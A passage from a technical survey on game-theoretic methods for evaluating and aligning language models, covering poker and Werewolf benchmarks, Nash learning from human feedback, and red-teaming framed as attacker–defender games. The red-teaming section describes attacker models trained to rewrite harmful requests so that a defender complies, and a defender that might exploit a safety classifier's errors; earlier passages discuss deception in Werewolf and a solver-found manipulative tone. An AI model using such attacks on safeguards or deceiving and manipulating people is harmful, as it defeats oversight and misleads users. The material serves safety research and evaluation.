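The programs were also far from equilibrium in Leduc poker, where their lowest exploitability was 0.91 chips per hand. The card-guessing search in the Student of Games experiments had reached about half that, with more simulations per decision. When the new programs tried to guess the hidden cards from the opponent's actions, their exploitability rose to 1.21, because a worst-case opponent can act in ways that make the guesses wrong. Ataraxos's belief network relies on similar guesses. It improved the program's Elo rating, but a higher rating doesn't rule out this kind of weakness.

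### Which ideas have survived

Regularisation has lasted better than R-NaD. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent both depend on regularisation, but they use a fixed reference policy or an entropy bonus instead of R-NaD's changing reference and transformed payoffs. Well-tuned PPO or MMD is now the sensible method to try first on a new two-player zero-sum game that is too large for tabular methods.

Regret matching is also still in use. It is central to both algorithms that AlphaEvolve produced, and CFR remains the most accurate choice when the game fits in memory. CFR can also be useful in much larger games, as Zhang and Sandholm showed with Obscuro in Fog of War chess.

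The evidence on PSRO is more mixed. The original neural-network version did badly in the five-game comparison, but the same loop worked well with exact best responses and a better meta-solver. This suggests that the main problem is the amount of computation needed to train each new policy, although the two sets of experiments used different games. PSRO also produces a table of how different policies do against one another, which a single self-play agent doesn't provide.

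Student of Games has fared worse as a general-purpose program, but its successors still search under hidden information, sampling the possible positions instead of listing them all.

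## How are these tools used to test and steer language models as strategic agents?

Language models now play many of the games for which researchers used to build specialised programs. Researchers apply computational game theory to these models in three ways. They test models in games where a program can compute or approximate perfect play. They solve a simplified version of a conversation and tell a model which approach to take. They also have models write a game's rules as code, so that a search program can choose the moves rather than the model.

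### Ranking models by their games

OpenSpiel already contains the games, so connecting a language model to it mainly requires writing a prompt. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) does this for Kuhn poker, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and simple payoff-table games such as the prisoner's dilemma. At each turn of Kuhn poker, the model receives its card, the betting so far and the legal actions, and must explain its reasoning before choosing an action.

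One planned measure was how often a model's moves match the equilibrium. In the published results, the models' explanations are instead sorted by keyword. The models included Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Kimi K2. An explanation containing "opponent" or "their strategy", for example, counts as opponent modelling, which was the largest category for Llama 3 70B in Kuhn poker. These categories are a poor measure of playing strength, because a model can write about its opponent and then make the wrong bet.

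Counting how often a model's moves match equilibrium moves can also miss exploitable play. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the second player takes only a third of its chances to bluff, so a model that never bluffs always makes the more common equilibrium move but is still exploitable. The mistake shows up only in how often the model bluffs over many hands.

The Kaggle Game Arena, for which OpenSpiel's developers made their recent releases, is a much larger project. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced the arena on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, in August 2025. It started with chess and ranked models using more than 100 matches between every pair. Google conceded that specialised chess programs would beat every frontier model, so a high rank showed only that a model did well against other models.

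Google DeepMind added heads-up (two-player) poker and Werewolf to Game Arena on 2 February 2026. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers have to identify them through conversation. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. The Werewolf ranking dates from 22 January, and several newer generations of models have appeared since.

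Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe the Arena's methods as of November 2026. Their suite has ten games, including chess, poker, Dark Hex, bargaining and a word-association game for teams, but not Werewolf. Perfect play is known for only two of them, checkers and Four in a Row. The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength γ and assumes that

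$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}.$$

Each game has the same total weight. To save money, the system requests fewer matches between two models once it is more than 95% confident which is stronger. This cut the number of matches by about 62% in the eight games without teams.

Elo makes the same assumption about win probabilities, so this method also handles cycles poorly. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the scheduler would rate every pairing as even and keep requesting the full number of matches, even if every result was predictable.

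### Does Werewolf test safety?

Kelly writes that games can be "controlled sandbox environments to evaluate agentic safety". Werewolf is meant to test how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives, without real-world consequences. But neither the announcement nor the November paper reports a safety result. The announcement contains only rankings and general descriptions of play, and the paper presents its results as capability profiles, savings in evaluation costs and a comparison of performance with price.

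It would be hard to judge from a Werewolf score whether a model would deceive a user. The game requires werewolves to lie, so a model that wins as a werewolf has shown that it can deceive when its role calls for it, but not that it would do so elsewhere. A low score isn't reassuring either, since the model might have lied well and lost for another reason, or not tried very hard. A single rating also mixes the ability to lie with the ability to spot liars, which most developers would want. Separate results for werewolves and villagers would be more useful, though they would still measure ability rather than willingness to deceive.

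The same goes for bluffing in poker. Equilibrium play requires it and all the players know the rules allow it, so a model that never bluffs is easier to beat but not more honest. To test whether a model is disposed to deceive, researchers would need a situation in which deception gives it an advantage, an honest option exists, and nobody has asked it to deceive.

### Poker against a near-perfect opponent

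Game Arena compares models with one another, while *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests them against a fixed and much stronger opponent, a program that approximates equilibrium play in two-player no-limit hold'em. GTO Wizard, which makes the program, sells software for studying poker. The results, published in March 2026, cover 14 language-model configurations, each of which played 5,000 hands without tools. The benchmark uses AIVAT, a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results, so an evaluation needs about a tenth as many hands.

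| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| Folds whenever possible | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |
| Plays at random | −284.9 ± 30.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the top three, but the improvement since GPT-4 is clear. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand.

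Some of the remaining losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited hands about 2% of the time. It also reraised before the flop only with its best hands, so an observant opponent would know that a reraise meant one of those hands.

The scores don't show how much an opponent that adapts could win. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake: choosing an action that loses money even against an equilibrium player, and choosing an action from the equilibrium mixture too often or too rarely. Their opponent doesn't adapt, so the benchmark detects only the first kind and would give a perfect score to a player who always chose rock in rock-paper-scissors.

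The loss is therefore a lower bound on what a worst-case opponent could win, apart from sampling error. Provost and colleagues expect the language models to be far more exploitable than their scores show, because the models randomize their actions too little.

GTO Wizard's program beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022, slightly more than its later margin against GPT-5.3. These results don't show that GPT-5.3 would beat Slumbot, because wins can form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) and the program may have improved between the matches.

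### Newly generated games

Another drawback of poker as a test is that models are trained on a great deal of writing about it. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating new two-player zero-sum card games. A program varies the deck, the betting rounds, what players can see and how they score their hands. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and can peek at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. When the hands are later scored, a pair of jacks earns a bonus and each king loses points.

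Twelve models played about 40,400 matches across 50 such games, playing every deal from both seats. The table shows seven of the models. A model's rating is relative to the average of all twelve, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how many more chips one will gain than the other.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Rating, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.72 (0.52 to 0.94) |
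| GPT-5.4 | April–May | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.73) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 0.63 (0.42 to 0.84) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April–May | 0.63 (0.56 to 0.70) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April–May | 0.45 (0.34 to 0.56) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.64) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | April–May | −2.56 (−2.67 to −2.45) |

Shadarevian and colleagues could compute exact equilibria for 27 of the 50 games, but the hardest were too large to solve. Against equilibrium play, five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions lost nothing against an equilibrium opponent. These results don't contradict the poker results, because the solved games are much smaller than hold'em.

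The models still didn't randomise as an equilibrium player would, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Surprisingly, they seem to have lost little by this. A best response gained only about 0.06 chips per deal against the top models and 0.13 against the weakest. But that calculation assumes the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, so its full exploitability could be higher.

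Another experiment tested how well the models themselves exploit an opponent. Three models wrote complete strategy programs, and others then played against those programs. Showing a player the opposing program raised its margin by an average of 0.72 chips per game. In five solved games, where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 without seeing the program and about 1 when shown it.

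Ratings from the card games also predicted how ten models would rank on six new games, including a market and a negotiation, with a correlation of 0.95. That is good evidence that GENSTRAT measures more than skill at cards. It is weaker evidence about real negotiations, where protecting a reputation is an important reason to deal honestly. The models had no reputation to protect, because each match was a single deal and they had no memory of earlier ones.

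### Solving a conversation

In these tests, the model has to work out its own strategy. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, had OpenSpiel do that part instead. Their paper, originally titled *States as Strings as Strategies*, turns a conversation into a game tree:

| Part of the game | In the conversation |
|---|---|
| Player | a language model representing one side |
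| Action | an instruction from a short list, such as a tone to use or a day to propose |
| Chance | the exact message the model writes after receiving the instruction |
| Information set | the messages so far, the player's private information and its own earlier instructions |
| End of the game | a limit on messages, or a language model's judgement that the conversation is over |
| Payoff | a language model's estimate of what each side gained |

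A model can write an unlimited number of messages, so restricting each player to a short list of four tones keeps the game tree small enough for CFR to handle.

In one of the three test games, players scheduled a meeting. Each player had a private list of free days and a private value for each day. The solver decided which day to propose, and the language model wrote the message. If the players agreed on a day, each received the value they had put on it, and otherwise both got nothing. In the second game, players traded fruit, and the solver chose the tone. In the third, they debated a topic, and the solver chose whether to appeal to logic, character or emotion.

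Gemp and colleagues used PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, and averaged the results over 200 generated games of each kind. The table shows what a player gained by switching from an unguided model to the CFR policy, and the NashConv when both players followed that policy.

| Game | Gain from following CFR | NashConv |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0.037 | 0.010 |
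| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

So the guidance helped, and the result was close to an equilibrium of the constructed game. But NashConv counts only deviations to other instructions on the list, so someone who made an argument the list didn't cover might do much better. The payoffs were also a language model's estimates, and the model didn't always follow its instructions in a recognisable way. In debates, a separate model identified the intended style from the message in 75 of 100 cases.

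Solving a new game tree for every conversation takes a lot of computation, so Gemp and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the solver's instructions. They then measured how often players would choose the model guided by this network over the unguided model to represent them. At equilibrium, players chose the guided model 76% of the time for trading fruit but only 44% of the time for scheduling meetings, probably because the network received too little information about which day was best.

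PSRO can add to the list of instructions. In the fruit game, it started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any", then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" by proposing new tones and keeping those that did best against the current mixture. Before these additions, "submissive" was the most likely instruction at equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues suggest that it may have worked by appealing to the other model's sense of fairness. If so, the solver had found a mildly manipulative tactic that no one had asked for, because it raised the payoff.

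Later work has tried to do without the hand-written list. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes a Werewolf program by Xu and others that groups similar messages from past games into a limited set of actions, then runs CFR on those actions. Other researchers train the model itself to reason strategically. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its guesses about its opponent's intentions match the opponent's actual reasoning, and they report an average improvement of 22.1% across several games.

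### Letting the model write the rules

Lehrach and colleagues use a language model mainly before play begins, whereas Gemp and colleagues needed one to run every step of the game. They give Gemini 2.5 Pro a game's rules in plain English and records of five games, and the model writes a Python version of the game in OpenSpiel's format. Automatic tests compare the code with the recorded games. When a test fails, the model receives the error and tries again, for up to 500 attempts.

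For games with hidden information, the model also writes a function that guesses what the player can't see. The function has to produce a complete sequence of events, including the hidden ones, that fits the player's observations. A standard tree search uses the code to simulate 1,000 continuations before each move.

Lehrach and colleagues compared this with having Gemini 2.5 Pro choose its moves directly. They used ten games, including four they invented so that the model couldn't have seen them before. The table shows the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches per game. A player that attempts an illegal move or crashes forfeits the match.

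| Game | Search wins | Wins by forfeit | Search losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Generalised chess (invented) | 200 | 189 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 0 |
| Generalised tic-tac-toe (invented) | 182 | 0 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadranto (invented, hidden information) | 166 | 16 | 26 |
| Hand of War (invented, hidden information) | 68 | 16 | 118 |

The search did at least as well as direct play in nine of the ten games. In backgammon, Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited every match, so that result shows only that it couldn't keep to the rules. Unlike in GENSTRAT, the players didn't get a list of legal moves. Connect Four and generalised tic-tac-toe are much better evidence that searching improves play, because forfeits decided almost none of those matches.

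Gin rummy, one of the other three games, was too complicated for the method. After 500 attempts, the code still failed about a fifth of its tests. The player using this code still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which forfeited at least 99% of the matches. But it forfeited 94% of its own matches against a search that used the correct rules.

A player built on correct code can still be easy to exploit. Searches that guess the hidden cards can remain far from equilibrium even when they have the exact rules, as the Student of Games tests on Leduc poker showed. The results here for hidden-information games are payoffs and win rates against particular opponents, so they don't measure exploitability.

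Newer models still benefit from the approach. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, and the search won 29–1 at Connect Four. Writing the code is also cheap, as all the experiments in the paper cost about $2 in model calls. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) describes training smaller models to write the code.

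Aguilar Martín's main concern is that code can pass every test and still be wrong in important situations. The tests come from random play, which may never reach the situations that good players aim for. The experiment demonstrated this by leaving a tiebreak rule out of the description of a small board game. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of games between competent players. Code without the rule could pass every test, yet a player using it won only 40.4% of games, compared with 49.5% for a player with the correct rules.

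If a rule comes up in a fraction *r* of random games, the chance that *N* test games all miss it is

$$(1-r)^N.$$

With *r* = 0.025, a set of five test games misses the rule 88% of the time, and a set of 100 misses it 8% of the time. Adding examples that included the rule didn't help in these experiments. The models translated the rules they were told but failed to infer the missing one.

Errors about hidden information can be even harder to notice. Aguilar Martín built a small game in which a faulty function for guessing the hidden state passed all 8,156 checks, but the agent using it then lost every match. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a competent player's game exposed the fault.

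## How have equilibrium methods been used to align language models?

Researchers also use equilibrium methods to train language models. In one approach, two copies of a model compete to write the answer people would prefer. In another, one model tries to provoke harmful answers from a second, which learns not to give them. The first approach began at Google DeepMind with *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023). Two of its contributors, Rémi Munos and Mark Rowland, had also worked on α-Rank and DeepNash.

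### Preferences that go in circles

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Most reward models use the same Bradley–Terry formula as the Game Arena ratings, with answers in place of players, so they can't represent cyclic preferences. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons. The reward model then gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

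With equal scores, the penalty keeps the language model where it started. If it started with probabilities of 80% for A and 10% each for B and C, people would prefer a rival that always answers C:

$$0.8\times0.7+0.1\times0.3+0.1\times0.5=64\%.$$

The scores also depend on which pairs people compared. If the data contain twice as many comparisons of A with B as of any other pair, A gets the highest score only because people compared it more often with B, its easiest opponent.

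Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Training becomes a game in which two players each choose a policy for answering prompts, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The payoffs add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. At equilibrium, no other policy's answers would be preferred to the equilibrium policy's answers more than half the time.

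In the example, the equilibrium gives each answer one third of the time. Against this mix, any single answer ties with itself, beats one answer and loses to the other, for an average of (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5.

It is less clear whether users are better off. Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of a population. In their example, three groups have preferences that form a cycle when combined. If the groups make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, RLHF always gives the same answer, and a small change in group sizes can make it switch to another. The equilibrium gives the three answers 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time and changes gradually with the group sizes. But each user still gets a random answer rather than the one their own group prefers.

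Strong cycles may also be rare. Someone who ranks three answers consistently can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three majorities in a population of such people can't average more than two-thirds. The 70% cycle above is possible only if some people's own preferences are cyclic.

Maximising a score can go wrong even when preferences don't form a cycle. In another example from the same paper, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, which predict every comparison perfectly. Suppose the model has to give the first answer twice as often as the second. A policy that gives the first answer two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average score of 0.73, higher than the third answer's 0.69. But people would prefer the third answer to the policy's answer 50.5% of the time. The second answer's high score raises the policy's average,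 but that answer can win only the third of comparisons in which the policy gives it.

### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues also add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, which is the model before this training:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu).$$

Here *P*(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. As in R-NaD, the opponent gains whatever the player loses through the penalty. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium.

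Their algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent. Each round starts by mixing the current policy with the reference:

$$\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\mu(y)^{\eta\tau}.$$

The program then raises the probability of answers that do well against this mixture:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^{\mu}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t^{\mu})\big).$$

In the three-answer example, suppose the reference and starting policies are both 80% A, 10% B and 10% C, so the first mixture has these probabilities too. Against it, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 36% and C 64%. With η = 1, the new probabilities are 79.8%, 8.7% and 11.5%, so most of the probability C gains comes from B.

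Unlike CFR or fictitious play, Nash-MD needs no average over past policies, which would mean storing many large models. Munos and colleagues proved that the latest policy itself converges, with a distance from the penalised game's equilibrium of at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}$$

after *T* rounds, measured by KL divergence. The proof assumes exact preferences and a separate probability for every answer. Even then the bound can be loose. With τ = 0.008, the value in their experiment, it is still 12.5 after 10,000 rounds, while the starting distance in the three-answer example is only about 0.5.

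One method trains language models with a policy gradient. The current model writes one answer, and a mixture of the current and reference models writes the other. The preference model compares the two, and its output is the reward. A parameter β sets the reference model's share of the mixture, from 0 (self-play) to 1 (a fixed opponent).

### The 2023 experiment

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model than any they trained, compare the summaries. The table shows how often PaLM 2 Large chose each model's summary over one from a model trained with RLHF.

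| Reference model's share of the opponent, β | Preferred to RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

The model trained against a fixed opponent overfit to it, beating that opponent 94% of the time but losing badly to all others.

The comparison with RLHF is harder to interpret. The preference model agreed with human judgements slightly more often than the reward model, at best about 78% against 76%, so better feedback may explain part of the gain. Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend to show that either method is superior. The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles, because the model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others.

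### Successors

The penalty stops Nash-MD from reaching the equilibrium of the original game. With τ = 0.1, it would settle on 58% A, 8% B and 34% C in the three-answer example, and a rival that always answers C would still win 60% of the time. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) solves this as R-NaD does, by periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy. Repeating the calculation with the new reference gives 30% A, 15% B and 55% C. The best rival now always answers B and wins 55% of the time. The policy is still circling the equilibrium of one third each, but it is getting closer.

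Wang and colleagues cite the R-NaD papers for this step and also describe a version that uses R-NaD's transformed payoffs. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, on safety prompts for three rounds. When GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's, it preferred the trained model's in 79.5% of comparisons and the starting model's in 9.6%. Training without self-play on the same number of prompts gave 30.1% and 15.7%. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B, general ability hardly changed, with the average on six benchmarks rising from 33.2 to 34.0.

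Another way to reach the original equilibrium is to drop the penalty. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved that an algorithm that counts the latest payoffs twice, much as WOP-CFR does with regrets, converges without the penalty. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. The three-answer cycle has one, but real prompts probably don't, because a language model can write nonsense that loses to every sensible answer.

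Sampling from the mixture makes Nash-MD slow. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) left it out of the language-model experiments in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Their method, Nash Prox, uses ordinary self-play with two penalties, one for moving away from the original model and one for moving away from a running average of its own weights.

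Nash Prox was tested on artificial games with cycles, where exploitability could be measured, and on Gemma-3-4B, where only win rates were reported. In the artificial games, Nash Prox did best, while online DPO, which assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, diverged. On the language model, a larger judge model preferred Nash Prox to online DPO 53% of the time, and online DPO to online IPO also 53% of the time. Online IPO is a self-play method for general preferences studied in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). Handling cycles therefore mattered much less on real prompts than in games designed to contain cycles.

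The practical version of *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) departs further from the theory. The model writes several answers to each prompt, an annotator rates them along with an answer from a stronger model, and training favours the higher-rated answer in pairs with clearly different ratings. Ratings can't represent cyclic preferences, so this version loses the main reason for using a game.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, rebuilt an equilibrium method and raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%. GPT-4o wrote the stronger answers, rated the training data and judged the final test, so it may have favoured models trained to resemble it. With open models as annotators, 62% of the gain remained for Llama and 82% for Mistral, which suggests that favouritism doesn't fully explain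 the gain. Each result comes from a single run, and Tsai and colleagues note that the theory's convergence guarantees don't apply to the practical version.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback*, Munos, Piot and colleagues (2024) extend the game to conversations with several turns. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) adds more players, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to image generators. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to explore new answers during training without a separate preference model.

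It is unclear whether any developer uses these methods for a deployed assistant. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* says that methods based on the Bradley–Terry model enabled InstructGPT, Claude and Gemini. The language models in the Nash experiments above had at most about 8 billion parameters.

### Red-teaming as a game

Red-teaming means looking for prompts that make a model misbehave, so that its developers can fix the problem before release. An attacking model trained against a fixed defender tends to repeat the attacks that work. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 78% of the attacks fell into two topics.

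Ma and colleagues, in a paper originally titled *Red Teaming Game*, treat a conversation as an extensive-form game in which an attacker and a defender take turns writing messages. Their solver closely follows PSRO, with a population of language models, and also rewards attackers for being different from one another. The researchers found many cycles among policies of middling strength, so they argue for keeping a population rather than a single attacker.

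Three later systems have no such population:

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | one model plays both roles | separate attacker and defender | separate attacker and defender |
| Training | both roles together | one side at a time | both sides together |
| Payoffs | zero-sum, plus rewards for format and for keeping the request's intent | zero-sum, plus a format reward for the attacker | not zero-sum |
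| Judge | assesses one answer | assesses one answer | compares two answers |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead a defender without changing the request's intent. The defender wins by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

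*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack and defence pull a shared model's weights in opposite directions. The method therefore trains separate models for attack and defence, and prepares the attacker with examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also object to zero-sum payoffs in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, which presents a system called AdvGame. If the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a helpful answer to a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. It generates training examples using running averages of the models' weights, a technique borrowed from the 2023 paper by Munos, who is also a co-author of this one.

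### The safety theorems

Self-RedTeam's theorem uses a simplified zero-sum game in which a judge gives the defender's answer *y* to prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) between −1 and 1. An answer counts as safe if its score is at least 0, and a plain refusal scores exactly 0. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's policy π_D then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every prompt }x.$$

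The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so its equilibrium payoff can't be below 0. If some prompt gave the defender a negative average score, the attacker would gain by always sending that prompt, so the two policies wouldn't be in equilibrium.

The guarantee covers only the average score on each prompt, so individual answers can still be harmful. Suppose the equilibrium payoff is 0 and the attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender could answer that prompt well nine times out of ten, scoring 0.2 each time, and harmfully once, scoring −1. The average is 0.08, which is above the equilibrium payoff, so the attacker has no reason to send the prompt and the defender loses nothing by leaving the mistake uncorrected.

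MAGIC rules this out with a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender has to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any answer the defender might give then scores at least as much as a refusal. If every prompt has a refusal or other safe reply that scores at least 0, every answer is safe:

$$r_D(x,y)\ge 0\quad\text{whenever }\pi_D(y\mid x)>0.$$

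This is a stronger conclusion, but most of it follows from the definition. A defender that gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt is safe by this standard whether or not anyone attacks it. Paulus and colleagues similarly observe that the defender's ideal policy in AdvGame doesn't depend on the attacker. The attacker matters in practice because training covers only a small share of possible prompts, and the attacker helps find those the defender still gets wrong.

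Both theorems also define safety by the judge's score, so a defender at equilibrium can give a harmful answer if the judge mistakes it for a safe one. Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues call computing the exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models, and Liu and colleagues say that reaching one exactly is difficult in practice. Self-RedTeam's training rewards also differ from those in its theorem, since training adds a bonus for refusing harmful requests and a penalty for refusing harmless ones.

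### Measured gains and costs

Liu and colleagues trained five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. Across 14 benchmarks, the method reduced the success rate of attacks on models that had already had safety training by 95% in the best case. Training on the game's rewards alone could make the models worse at ordinary conversation, so Liu and colleagues added an option to mix in examples of normal answers.

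Wen and colleagues report that MAGIC blocked more attacks without making the model less helpful. They used the safety classifier Qwen3Guard as the judge in training and, by default, in testing, so a defender that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would look safer than it was, although they also compared Qwen3Guard's judgements with GPT-4o's. Requiring the defender to write out its reasoning in a set format, as Self-RedTeam does, reduced its general ability, so MAGIC requires this only of the attacker.

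AdvGame made Qwen2.5-7B more resistant to attacks while preserving or improving its usefulness. Its trained attacker can also test other models.

### How much comes from game-playing research?

The preference-learning methods Nash-MD and Magnetic Preference Optimization use penalties and reference policies much as R-NaD does, with proofs of the same kind. Preference-learning methods seem to borrow the mathematics of computational game theory but not its software. For example, Tiapkin and colleagues ran their language-model experiments with TRL, Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models.

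Exploitability is harder to carry over to language models. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, recommend measuring the duality gap, which in the preference game is the NashConv of two players using the same policy. For the starting policy in the three-answer example, the gap is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. A real prompt has too many possible answers to search for the best response. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore measured exploitability only in artificial games, and Wang and colleagues plotted the duality gap for Kuhn poker.

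Among the red-teaming systems, Ma and colleagues' solver is the closest to DeepMind's methods because it uses a population and measures progress by exploitability. The main results for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are success rates for particular attacks. As with DeepNash's match results, a low rate may mean only that the attackers missed a weakness. A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the finished defender, as Timbers and colleagues did for game-playing agents.

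## Can equilibrium analysis describe the AI agents that alignment research worries about?

Alignment researchers worry about AI agents that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, and about what happens when agents from many developers interact. Game theory is an obvious way to describe such problems, and several research agendas use its concepts, though they use DeepMind's algorithms much less.

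*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research programme on helping people and machines find outcomes that are better for all of them. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind, but it doesn't cite OpenSpiel, PSRO or α-Rank, which all existed by then. It does cite CFR, as poker research that later proved useful in games where the players' interests only partly conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) discusses miscoordination, conflict and collusion between AI agents, but its chapters on those subjects don't mention OpenSpiel, PSRO, α-Rank, DeepNash or Student of Games. The survey of game-theoretic alignment by Cai and colleagues doesn't cite any of these five either, though it refers in passing to Gemp and colleagues, who used OpenSpiel to guide language models.

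A missing citation doesn't show that a tool is useless, and these texts are more about problems than software. But Dafoe and colleagues also give a reason to look elsewhere, which is that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two actions each and only rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Yet machine-learning papers direct about 10–15% of their citations of multi-agent work to games of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers. (The count is rough, because it sorts papers by keywords such as "chess".)

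The distance from zero-sum games is one problem. Another is that AI agents may violate each of the assumptions equilibrium analysis makes about what the players want, what they can do and how their choices are related.

### Are the payoffs known and fixed?

To compute an equilibrium, someone has to specify what every player wants. If an agent's goals emerged from training, those goals may be what researchers are trying to find out. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' preferences as given and leave getting them right to alignment research.

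Uncertainty about payoffs can leave players worse off even when their interests are compatible. In one example, two researchers each choose between problems C and D. The second prefers C whatever the first does, while the first is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the first knows the second's preferences, both choose C and each gets 1. But the payoffs imply that the first should choose D if they think there is more than about a 48% chance that the second will. The second still chooses C, so the first works alone and gets 0, while the second gets 0.5.

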